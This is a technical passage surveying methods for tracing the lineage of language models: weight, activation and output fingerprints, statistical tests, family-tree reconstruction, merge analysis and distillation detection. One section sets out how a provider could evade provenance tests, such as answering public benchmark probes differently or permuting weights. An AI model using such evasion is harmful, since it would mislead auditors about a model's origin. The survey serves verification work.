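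A more recent weight test summarizes each model by the spectra of certain feed-forward matrices, which reordering does not change. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), both this test and an adapted version of HuRef's test perfectly separated related from unrelated models, but on only 29 pairs. Even if all 29 pairs had been unrelated, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The paper lists chance matches in large model collections as an open problem.

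### Comparing activations

REEF starts by giving both models the same 200 statements and recording the activations at one layer. For each model, the investigator makes a 200-by-200 table of how similar each statement's activations are to every other statement's. The score, centered kernel alignment, measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √[HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)]

Here X and Y are the two sets of activations. HSIC centers both tables, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the sum by a constant. Two models score 1 if they arrange the statements in the same pattern, regardless of the order of their hidden units. The models can also have different widths, so the test still works if someone has removed whole units from one of them.

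At layer 18, REEF gave models derived from Llama-2-7B an average score of 0.997 and unrelated models 0.222, a gap wide enough that almost any threshold would work. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF with 34 models on the harder task of picking the right source from a list of candidates. REEF ranked the correct source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. An investigator can therefore expect REEF to find the right family more reliably than the exact parent.

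### Scores that follow the training data

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how similar shared training text alone can make models. They gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts and listed the 20 next tokens that each model's late activations favored most. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

Unrelated models scored 0.22 on average. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.39 against the bases their weights came from, but three pairs of Pythia models, which share training data and no weights, scored higher, at 0.48. After correcting for shared vocabulary, the scores were closer, at 0.33 and 0.35 respectively. Models that other organizations had trained on the same collection of text also had elevated scores, including one with a different architecture.

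Each of the two leading averages covers only three pairs, and the distilled models had been heavily retrained. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.81, far above any pair that shared only data. A very high score therefore points to descent, but a middling one could come from either descent or shared data.

Li and colleagues studied the same problem using models whose whole training history they controlled. They trained a small model on web text, then trained it further on either children's stories or program code. For comparison, they gave the same further training to a second model, trained on the same web text but from different random weights. The table compares each resulting model with the first model. "Weight spread" is a score based on how much attention weights vary in each layer.

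| Further training | Descendant? | Weight spread | REEF | Raw weights | Invariant terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Yes | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Stories | No | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| Code | Yes | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| Code | No | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.301 | 0.026 |

Weight spread rates the unrelated model trained on stories as much closer to the original than the original's own descendant trained on code. REEF scores the unrelated code model slightly above the true descendant. Li and colleagues conclude that all four scores mostly track the similarity of the training text. Their results support this for weight spread and REEF, but less so for raw weights and invariant terms. Those two score the true descendant higher in both comparisons, and fail on code only if the investigator uses a fixed high threshold. Each row is a single small model, so the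 exact values may not carry over to large ones.

### A fingerprint from the random starting weights

Li and colleagues propose a test called SeedPrint, which looks for a trace of the random weights a model had before any training. Even untrained models predict some tokens much more often than others. When the researchers fed random tokens to a small untrained model, its most frequent prediction for the next token came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token would by chance. That token depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. This bias arises because the layers' activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the activations for different texts in a common direction. Attention then strengthens the effect.

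Training hides most of this preference but leaves a faint correlation in the last hidden layer. To detect it, the investigator gives both models the same random inputs and averages each activation in that layer over those inputs. For each activation whose average is among the highest in both models, the investigator ranks the inputs by how strongly they excite it in each model and measures how well the two rankings agree. A statistical test then checks whether these agreements are higher than the same procedure gives for two tables of random numbers. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

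The trained models matched their own starting weights, while models trained on the same text in the same order but from different seeds did not match. SeedPrint also classified all four models in the table above correctly. It is the best available answer to the problem of shared data, though the controlled experiments used small models and the largest model tested had 7 billion weights. The signal also fades with further training. After 500 billion more tokens, Code Llama had a p-value of 0.002, which is a match if Llama-2 is the only candidate parent, but not if the investigator tests ten candidates and tightens the threshold to account for them.

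### Next-token agreement

The insurer can run these white-box tests only if the vendor hands over the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test that only requires querying the models. The investigator draws short random prompts, avoiding ones like "To be or not to" that have an obvious continuation, and records each model's most likely next token. If an API's answers vary, the investigator repeats the prompt and records the most common token. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token.

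The investigator then measures how often the delivered model agrees with several control models, which resemble the suspected parent in purpose and ability but can't be its ancestors. The delivered model has to agree with the suspected parent more often than with any control, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

Suppose the delivered model agrees with its declared base on 62 of 100 prompts, and with the closest control on 45. The test for a difference between two proportions is

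z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[2p̄(1 − p̄) / n]

where p̄ is the average of the two proportions and n is the number of prompts. Here z = 0.17 / 0.0705, or about 2.4. If the true agreement rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the base's favor would occur with probability p of about 0.008.

Whether that is low enough depends on how many comparisons the investigator made. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control gives the largest p-value, so 0.008 is low enough if the declared base is the only candidate and the other controls' p-values meet their stricter thresholds.

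Now suppose the insurer doesn't trust the declaration and tests ten possible parents separately. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the best candidate needs p of at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so 0.008 is too high. With 400 prompts and the same rates, the counts are 248 and 180, z is about 4.8, and p is below one in a million, which is low enough even with a thousand candidates.

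Nikolić and colleagues avoid the extra correction by pooling all candidates and controls and finding the model most similar to the delivered one. If it is a control, they report no parent. If it is a candidate, it has to beat all the others, including the other candidates. Two close relatives on the candidate list, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, can therefore tie, leaving the investigator with no verdict even when the delivered model clearly comes from one of them.

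The pooled test was tried on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and the other of smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child links (its recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance between independent models becomes statistically significant. A tiny p-value shows that the agreement is real, but shared training data could still explain it.

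The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialized medical and programming models. A model for car-repair customers will agree with another customer-service model more than with a poem generator, so the insurer needs controls that do similar work. But a control that secretly descends from the same base would hide a true relationship. Choosing the prompts on which the known models disagree most reduced the number needed from 3,000 to about 500 without loss of accuracy, although the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold.

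### Shared wrong answers

The fingerprinting method Stemma, published in July 2026, compares models by their answers to multiple-choice questions instead of by their next tokens. A model's choice among four options is easier to compare than its wording, which can vary widely and depends on the instructions a provider puts around the user's question.

The investigator starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, and puts each to the suspected source in four versions, so that every option appears once under each letter. A question has to meet several conditions to stay in the pool:

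- *Stability*: the source picks the same option in more than half of the versions.
- *Robustness*: on average, that option is at least as probable as its closest rival, so that a little further training is less likely to change the choice.
- *Rarity*: an unrelated background model picks the same option in fewer than half of the versions.
- The source's answer must be wrong.

The last condition applies the philologists' principle of common errors. The rarity condition excludes tempting mistakes that unrelated models often make independently. The investigator keeps the 40 questions with the best combination of robustness and rarity, asks the suspect model all four versions of each, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source model's.

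*Stemma* illustrates the effect with Qwen2.5-7B as the source. On 40 selected questions, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the source 39 times. Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same developer but separate origins, matched the source 10 times, no better than guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21. Most of the increase in the gap between the two models therefore came from removing questions on which the unrelated model would have matched the source.

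The main evaluation used 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, drawn from 56 public models. Stemma's AUC was 0.967, meaning a random related pair scored higher than a random unrelated pair about 97% of the time. Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. One percent of the 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven pairs, and the same models recur across many pairs, so the threshold is less certain than a figure like 87.8% suggests.

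Next-token agreement reached an AUC of only 0.556 on the same pairs, close to chance, mostly because base models received plain text while chat models received the same text inside a chat template. When every model received plain text, its AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, though Stemma still found more relatives at a 1% false positive rate. The insurer probably can't remove the template around the vendor's model, which is a good reason to prefer Stemma. But a model that answers only questions about cars may refuse an exam question on chemistry. Stemma counts a refusal as a mismatch, so the insurer should check the refusal rate before treating a low score as evidence that the models are unrelated.

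### False alarms in a large search

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, a test can flag more unrelated models than related ones if most of the models tested are unrelated. Suppose a company learns that a base model has a dangerous fault and screens 1,000 models for descendants, of which 10 are related. At Stemma's published rates, the screen would find about 9 of the 10. It would also flag 1% of the other 990, or about 10 models, so a flagged model would be slightly more likely to be unrelated than related.

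The odds after a positive result equal the odds before it times the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, here 0.878/0.01, or about 88. In the large screen, the odds rise from 10:990 to about 0.89:1, a probability of 47%. The insurer has a declared base and might have given that declaration an even chance of being true. In that case, the same result raises the probability to about 99%.

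The company could retest the 19 flagged models with a different method, which would help most if the two methods made unrelated mistakes. If both respond to shared training data, the second may well wrongly flag the same models as the first. A second test that depends on something else would be better, such as SeedPrint where the weights are available. *Stemma* warns against basing an accusation on its score alone, and recommends reading it alongside documentation, licenses and development records.

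### Providers who try to avoid detection

All of these accuracy figures for black-box tests apply only to a provider who does not adapt to the test. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the provider doesn't know the prompts or the controls. Stemma assumes that the provider may know the general method but doesn't filter or alter the answers to its questions. Because those questions come from a public benchmark, a provider who expected the test could train the model to answer them differently, or detect them and pass them to another model. A private set of questions would make this harder. The published figures don't measure how often the tests would catch a provider who tried to evade them.

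White-box tests are harder for the provider to evade, but evasion is still possible. Reordering the weights defeats a comparison of raw weights without harming the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat REEF by training a model to move its activations away from the original's, and the model became unusable. This result is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues designed REEF themselves, and a determined opponent might find a better way to defeat it.

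### Two public accusations

The July 2025 accusation against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE used a weight-spread score like those in the table above. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains the theory behind the score, which is that the pattern of standard deviations in a model's attention weights stays stable throughout training. According to Zhang (2025), in the news site TMTPost, the accusers reported a correlation of 0.927 with Qwen2.5-14B. They also found a copyright line naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei's lab replied that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025).

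Neither piece of evidence is decisive. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this kind of score reached 0.950 for two models with separate origins. The copyright line suggests that Huawei's engineers reused some of Qwen's code, which they could have done without using its weights. The Decoder noted that an archived copy of the deleted analysis survives, but the dispute appears never to have been publicly resolved.

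A South Korean dispute over whether one model derived from another ended within days. On January 1, 2026, the head of a rival startup claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The startup's head cited 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a layer, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage could have lost its place in a government project over the claim, because the project required models trained from scratch.

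These parameters are a poor choice for a fingerprint. They usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive, so two unrelated sets can point in nearly the same direction. If each set has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, and the two vary independently, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.18²), or about 0.97. Measuring the same parameters in a few unrelated models would have shown whether 96.8% was unusual.

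Upstage answered the next day with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the affair ended with technical verification and a public apology. Upstage could clear itself quickly because it had kept a record of how the model developed from its starting point. The insurer can write into its contract that the vendor must keep its logs and checkpoints and show them to an independent examiner on request.

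## Building the family tree and finding its direction

A similarity score between two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which is older, but a set of scores can still link a group of models into a tree. One simple way is to convert the scores to distances and choose the links with the smallest total distance that connect every model (a minimum spanning tree). Suppose this links the vendor's model to its declared base on one side and to a public repair-advice model on the other. If the base is the oldest, the public model descends from the vendor's, but if the public model is the oldest, the vendor's descends from it. Choosing the oldest model in any such tree fixes the direction of every link, since all the links must point away from it. The six links of a seven-model tree could point in 64 combinations, but only seven of these have a single origin.

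The insurer therefore needs to identify both the links and the root correctly. How well it can do either depends on what it can observe.

### Trees from generated text

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) takes its distance from population genetics. Prompts correspond to genes, and the possible next tokens to alleles, the variants of a gene. A model corresponds to a population, because it produces each variant with a certain frequency. The investigator sends every model the same prompts many times and estimates P(a|g), the share of answers to prompt g that begin with token a. The similarity of two models is

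S = Σ P₁(a|g)·P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where each sum covers all prompts and tokens, and the distance is D = −log S. Suppose one model continues "The mechanic checked the" with "oil" 75% of the time and "brakes" 25%, while another splits evenly. The numerator is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.56. S is then 0.89 and the distance 0.11.

Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 answers to each, or 4,096 short queries per model. When two models split text into tokens differently, the method compares the first four characters of their answers instead. Neighbor joining then builds a tree from the distances between models.

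Yax and colleagues checked the method on nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed the parents. Five of the nine had no descendants in the group. Two of these came from OpenChat 3.5, two from OpenHermes 2.5 and one from Zephyr, and all three of those parents came from Mistral 7B. Given only the five models without descendants, neighbor joining recovered the true branching, whether the prompts were cut from mathematical text or from code. The result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because five models have only 15 possible fully branched unrooted trees.

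The root was correct with the mathematical prompts but not with the code prompts. Neighbor joining produces an unrooted tree, so the software had to add a root to draw it. Yax and colleagues drew their larger trees without a root. Those trees put Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch, beside its descendants.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 305 models by their whole answers to 600 prompts. A sentence-embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A fixed random projection then compressed each model's lists into 128 numbers, and the distance between two models was the straight-line distance between their compressed lists. A classifier trained on these numbers separated documented relatives from random pairs with an AUC of about 0.99, compared with 0.79 for one trained on PhyloLM's distances. The test sets had only about 33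 pairs each.

To root their tree, Wu and colleagues used the midpoint method, which finds the longest path between any two models and puts the root halfway along it. This places the root correctly if the lineages at both ends have changed at the same rate since they separated. If one has moved 2 units from the common ancestor and the other 8, the method puts the root 5 units from each end, which is 3 units too far along the faster lineage. Any model that branched off within those 3 units ends up on the wrong side of the root.

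Wu and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt the assumption. They infer from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma models changed faster than Llama models. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on increasing amounts of mathematical data. Ten examples moved it 0.69 from its starting point, and 10,000 examples moved it only 0.80. Most of the movement came from the first ten examples, so distance is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model has had.

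The root of a tree containing Llama, Qwen and Gemma also can't represent a shared ancestral set of weights, because developers pretrained the three separately. The tree does run broadly from 2023 models to 2025 models, so it is a reasonable picture of how the field changed, but that order is weak evidence about whether one particular model came from another.

### Direction from the training examples

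Output probabilities can show which of two related models is the parent. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and a child inherits much of its parent's increase. The child should therefore fit the parent's examples about as well as the parent does, and fit its own examples better than the parent does. Ogawa and colleagues use this difference in a method called TRACE.

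The investigator needs a set of example prompts and answers for each task that any model in the tree trained on. For a prompt x and an answer y with |y| tokens, the fit of model m is its average log-probability per token:

S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ log p_m(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

For each task, the investigator computes δ(f→m), the average of S_m − S_f over the examples, where f is a candidate parent of m. If δ is 0.40, m typically assigns each correct token about 1.5 times the probability f does, since e^0.40 is 1.49. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, so unlike a similarity score, δ depends on their order.

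If f is the parent, δ should be large for the one task m has just trained on and near zero for the rest. An earlier ancestor should show increases on at least two tasks. If f is really a descendant of m, at least one value should be negative, because f has since learned something m never trained on. For models on separate branches, there should be at least one increase and one decrease. TRACE combines these patterns in one score:

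s(f→m) = d₁ − max(d₂, |d_min|)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest and second-largest values of δ across the tasks, and d_min is the smallest.

Suppose a vendor trained base model G on summaries to make P, then P on repair conversations to make M, then M on translations to make C. The investigator knows the tasks and that G is the base, but not the order of P, M and C. The invented values below are the results of testing G, P and C as possible parents of M.

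| Candidate parent of M | Repairs | Summaries | Translations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (the parent) | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 |
| G (the grandparent) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| C (a child) | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.35 | 0.01 − 0.35 = −0.34 |

The grandparent has the same largest value as the parent, but loses most of it because M also fits the summaries much better than G does. The child scores below zero. Since every δ is a difference between two models' fits, these rows also determine the scores of all the other pairs:

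| Candidate parent | Child P | Child M | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P | – | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| M | −0.39 | – | 0.34 |
| C | −0.41 | −0.34 | – |

Giving each model its highest-scoring parent produces the right chain here, from G to P to M to C. With noisier scores, two models could each be chosen as the other's parent. TRACE prevents this with the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring set of arrows that gives every model except the root one parent and leaves every model reachable from the root. The algorithm starts with each model's highest-scoring parent. If arrows form a loop, it temporarily treats the loop as a single model, lowers the score of each arrow entering the loop by the score of the arrow it would replace, and chooses again. In the example, the chain's scores total 0.99, compared with 0.41 if P, M and C were all children of G.

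### How well TRACE works

Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 trees they trained themselves, five from each of five designs. The base models had 3 or 8 billion weights, and most trees had seven models. The table gives the share of models to which each method assigned the correct parent, first with examples from the actual training data and then with held-out examples of the same kind.

| Method | Access | Training examples | Held-out examples |
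|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE with the score above | Probabilities | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| TRACE with task lists | Probabilities | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| Minimum spanning tree from output similarity | Text | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Every model a child of the base | None | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Guessing a parent at random would be right about 17% of the time. The version that uses task lists records which tasks each model fits noticeably better than the base does, then searches for a candidate parent whose list is one task shorter. It did best with the training examples, but it requires a threshold for "noticeably", which Ogawa and colleagues chose using trees whose history they knew.

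With held-out examples, TRACE does only slightly better than output similarity, and in some trees it does no better. In the five trees built from the 8-billion-weight model, TRACE found 23% of the parents, fewer than it would have found by calling every model a child of the base. In one tree that Ogawa and colleagues trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, TRACE found every parent using the training examples but only half using held-out ones, while output similarity found 87%.

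The method mostly detects memory of particular examples. When the probes were training examples, models still fit 22 of the 24 tasks their ancestors had trained on better than the base model did. With held-out examples, the count fell to 11 of 24, about what chance would give. A model's own most recent task was easier to detect and showed up in 25 of 32 cases even with held-out examples, but distinguishing a parent from a grandparent depends on detecting the ancestors' tasks.

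All of these results assume that the investigator knows the root. When it is unknown, Ogawa and colleagues pick the model whose fit varies least from task to task, on the theory that each round of training makes a model's fit more uneven. This method found the root in 22 of 25 trees with training examples and 15 of 25 with held-out ones. Using the estimated root reduced parent accuracy to 0.710 with training examples and 0.475 with held-out ones.

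The trees were also simpler than many real lineages. Every step used one task and the same training settings, and no model was missing. If a vendor trains on repairs and summaries together, the true parent will show two large increases and score like a grandparent.

Reused data can also make TRACE name the wrong parent. Suppose the insurer receives an updated model and wants to know whether the vendor trained it from the previous version. If the vendor instead retrained the base model on the old conversations plus some new ones, the update would fit the old conversations as well as the previous version does and the new ones better, which is the pattern expected of a child model. TRACE would then name the previous version as the parent, although the update didn't start from its weights. The insurer could ask for the training conversations and for an API that returns the probability of a supplied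 answer, but checkpoints from the training run would answer this question more reliably.

### Direction from weights

The links are much easier to find with access to the weights. Ogawa and colleagues also built minimum spanning trees from the distances between weights, and these contained every true link in all 25 trees. But a distance between weights is still symmetric, so it can't show which model in a linked pair is the parent.

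*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) adds a measure of direction. Its method, MoTHer, first averages the distance between corresponding weight matrices over the layers. In a family of 21 models, this average correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between models in the tree. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, MoTHer uses the rank of the difference between their weight matrices. If two siblings each have a rank-16 update, each differs from the base by a matrix of rank at most 16, but they can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 32, so the lower rank indicates the parent.

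For direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a distribution has:

k = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

The sum is over layers, and μ is the mean weight in each layer. A layer whose weights follow a bell curve contributes 3, and a few unusually large weights raise that value. Horwitz and colleagues found that k rises during broad training, such as pretraining, and falls when a model specializes in a narrow task. They suggest that varied data pushes some weights to extremes that are unnecessary for a narrow task.

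MoTHer scores each possible arrow by the distance between the two models it connects, and adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the kurtosis changes in the wrong direction. It then uses the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total score. The investigator has to specify whether each model went through broad or narrow training, because the expected change in kurtosis depends on the type of training. That would be hard for a model like Composer 2, which went through several kinds.

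Most of the tests used image-recognition models. MoTHer found the right parent and direction for all the models whose LoRA corrections varied in rank, for 96% of those with a fixed rank, and for 94% of the fully fine-tuned models. Random guessing would get about 5%. The errors with full fine-tuning came from the kurtosis score. Accuracy fell to 79% in a tree of 121 models over five generations. In a test on five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer's only error was making version 1.4 a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings.

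The evidence that kurtosis works more widely is not strong. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that earlier measures of direction, including kurtosis, often fail to generalize, and they use upload times instead. Upload times are a sensible default for a large public collection, since people usually publish a parent before its descendants. They are less conclusive in a dispute, because an upload date shows only that a model existed by then. Its developer may have trained it much earlier, or someone else may have re-uploaded an old model under a new name.

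### Steps that cannot be reversed

Some changes to a model's weights discard information, which makes it easier to tell which model came from the other. Quantization, for example, might round both 0.1372 and 0.1419 to 0.14. Nobody can recover the missing digits from the rounded copy alone, so if rounding model A's weights gives exactly model B's, B probably came from A.

Alternatively, someone could have restored B to a high-precision format and trained it a little to make A. A's weights should then cluster closely around B's rounded values, because so little training would barely move them. If A were the original, its weights would be spread across the gaps between the rounded values. A long training run could blur this difference, but then rounding A would no longer reproduce B.

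Horwitz and colleagues' atlas identifies quantized models by their reduced precision and smaller number of distinct weight values. It also shows that 99.41% of the quantized models on Hugging Face have no recorded descendants, so the rule that a quantized model has no descendants will usually be right.

A similarity score alone would not show this evidence, so the investigator has to look at the values themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that their tool can label a 4-bit copy of a base model as a fine-tune, because heavy rounding and light training reduce the cosine similarity by about the same amount.

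Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, gives similar evidence. If two models match except that one has zeros where the other has ordinary values, the one with zeros almost certainly came later, since further training would not restore the values that pruning removed. Added vocabulary is weaker evidence, because although a child often has extra rows of weights for new tokens, a developer can also delete rows to make a model smaller.

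Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such mark. In a small test by one developer, a prototype called *Stemma* (not the question-based fingerprint of the same name) gave the right direction for all seven pairs that involved quantization, pruning or added vocabulary. It gave no answer for the three pairs that involved only further training. The same developer also checked whether weights grow during fine-tuning. Between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the size of all eight sampled weight matrices fell in a small Qwen model and rose in a small SmolLM model, so a rule based on growth would have given the wrong direction for one of the two families.

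### Models with more than one parent

A tree allows each model only one parent, so it must misplace a merged model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes base B twice, giving W₁ and W₂, and then averages them to make M. Changes from separate training runs are usually almost at right angles to each other, so if W₁ and W₂ are each 1 unit from B, they are about 1.41 units apart. M lies halfway between them and is about 0.71 units from W₁, W₂ and B.

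The three shortest links all involve the merged model M, so a minimum spanning tree puts it in the middle. Even when the tree is correctly rooted at the base B, it shows M as B's only child and W₁ and W₂ as M's children, when they are actually its parents. Rules that treat the model closest to the base as the oldest also fail, because a merge can be closer to the base than its parents are. In the prototype's test, a real merge was 0.00068 from the base, while its parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away.

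The atlas avoids the problem by recording lineages as a directed acyclic graph, in which a model can have several parents but no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Language models are merged often enough to require a structure that allows several parents. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among them as among vision models.

An investigator with the weights can also estimate who the parents were and how much each contributed. Most merges are weighted sums, at least approximately, so the obvious approach is to find the proportions α that best satisfy

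y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where y is a sample of the merged model's weights and each x is the same sample from a candidate parent. Bin Adil and Aamir explain why this fails in practice. Models with the same base have almost identical weights, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so very different sets of proportions fit almost equally well and the answer is mostly noise.

They solve this by requiring the proportions to add up to 1. The equation then becomes

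y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where x₀ is the shared base. Only the changes made by fine-tuning remain, and these point in different directions. Suppose two weights are (10, 10) in the base, (11, 10) in one parent and (10, 12) in the other, and the merged model has (10.6, 10.8). Subtracting the base leaves (0.6, 0.8) for the merged model and (1, 0) and (0, 2) for its parents. The only solution is 0.6 of one parent and 0.4 of the other. When proportions fitted this way total less than 1, the remainder belongs to the base.

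Adding candidate parents always improves the fit a little, so a good fit does not prove that a merge took place. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much a mixture of candidates reduces the error left by the best single parent. The reduction is close to 100% for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge that was later fine-tuned. An ordinary fine-tune that resembles one of the candidates can reach about 25% by chance, so they call a model a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%.

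They tested the method on three models. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer, following a recipe its author published. Fitting a mixture of the two removed 78% of the error left by the best single parent. The estimated proportions had a correlation with the published ones of 0.999 for the attention layers and 0.970 for the feed-forward layers.

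Monarch-7B was harder because its recipe discards some of each parent's changes at random. The tool estimated the parents' proportions at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the mixture removed only 22% of the remaining error, so the tool did not classify Monarch as a merge. Two of the parents had also changed in almost the same direction, with a correlation of 0.987, which makes the split between them less certain than the close match suggests.

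The MoTHer team had earlier tested a simpler approach on image models. They took three separately pretrained models, averaged each pair in equal parts, fine-tuned the results, and compared the weights with those of each possible parent. Cosine similarity identified both parents every time, but it did not reliably show how much each had contributed. One merged model scored 0.976 against one parent and 0.192 against the other, even though each had contributed half. This was probably because the first parent had much larger weights, which dominated the direction of the average.

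These results depend on the list of candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir's third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch and two decoys, the method correctly gave Monarch a share of 1.000. When the list included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch itself, the method gave one of the grandparents a share of 0.44. The tool again did not classify the model as a merge, but an investigator who looked only at the shares could easily have mistaken them for the proportions used in a merge.

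## Identifying the teacher of a distilled model

Comparing weights could confirm the base model the insurer declared and still miss a teacher, because a student receives none of its teacher's weights and may also have a different architecture and tokenizer. The investigator therefore has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's writing and in the probabilities it assigns to text.

Ordinary fingerprints do not detect a teacher's influence on a distilled model. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) distilled 64 students from four larger models that handle both images and text. They ran seven existing fingerprinting methods, including HuRef and REEF, on student-teacher pairs. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.51, no better than guessing.

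### Word choice and grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher by finding the candidate whose writing was most similar to the student's. They used five open models as teachers and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the student. Direct measures of text similarity performed about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.53. Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to the student's text was also unreliable. Gemma 2, for instance, assigned unusually low probabilities to film summaries written by its own student.

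Grammar was more informative. "The worn brakes squealed" follows the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and each teacher used some patterns of this kind more than others. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by the 50 most common four-word patterns. On the students' texts, it was 51% to 71% accurate across seven data sets, compared with 20% for guessing.

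A classifier that used short word sequences instead of grammar scored 44% to 68%. It was 2 to 13 points behind the grammar-based classifier on six data sets and a point ahead on the seventh, so word choice carries some information about the teacher once a classifier has learned which phrases distinguish the teachers. Several of these figures differ by as much as 8 points between the paper's text and its table, so the size of grammar's advantage is uncertain. Both classifiers must also pick one of the five teachers, even for a student that learned from none of them.

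### Adding a point of comparison

A teacher may give a student's answer a high probability simply because the question was easy. Huang and colleagues correct for this in a test called DistillTrace. They put each question to the suspected student and to several unrelated reference models, then measure how much more probability the teacher assigns to the suspected student's answer than to the reference models' answers. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether these differences are positive more often, and by more, than chance would explain.

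With 200 questions and four reference models, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and detected 33% of students at a 1% false-positive rate. Changing the suspect's sampling settings, such as its temperature (how randomly it chooses each token), reduced the detection rate to 10%. The method requires only text from the suspect, but it requires token probabilities from the teacher, which many commercial providers don't supply.

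If the student's weights are public, investigators may need only API access to the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng et al., 2025) uses the student's weights to generate inputs on which the student is very confident, then looks for the candidate teacher whose outputs best match the student's. The paper tests this only on image classifiers and image generators. For classifiers, the method adjusts its artificial images in small steps, which is harder to do with text because text consists of separate tokens.

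### Reference-based detection

The most developed method for language models compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe it as black-box, but it requires the probabilities that the suspect assigns to supplied text, so it is gray-box in the terms used here. It has four steps:

1. List the candidate teachers, and choose a reference model from before the suspected distillation. For the insurer this would be the declared base.
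2. Collect each candidate's answers to about 200 public questions, called probes. Cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens so that differences in length do not decide the result.
3. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer under the suspect and under the reference, and subtract the second from the first.
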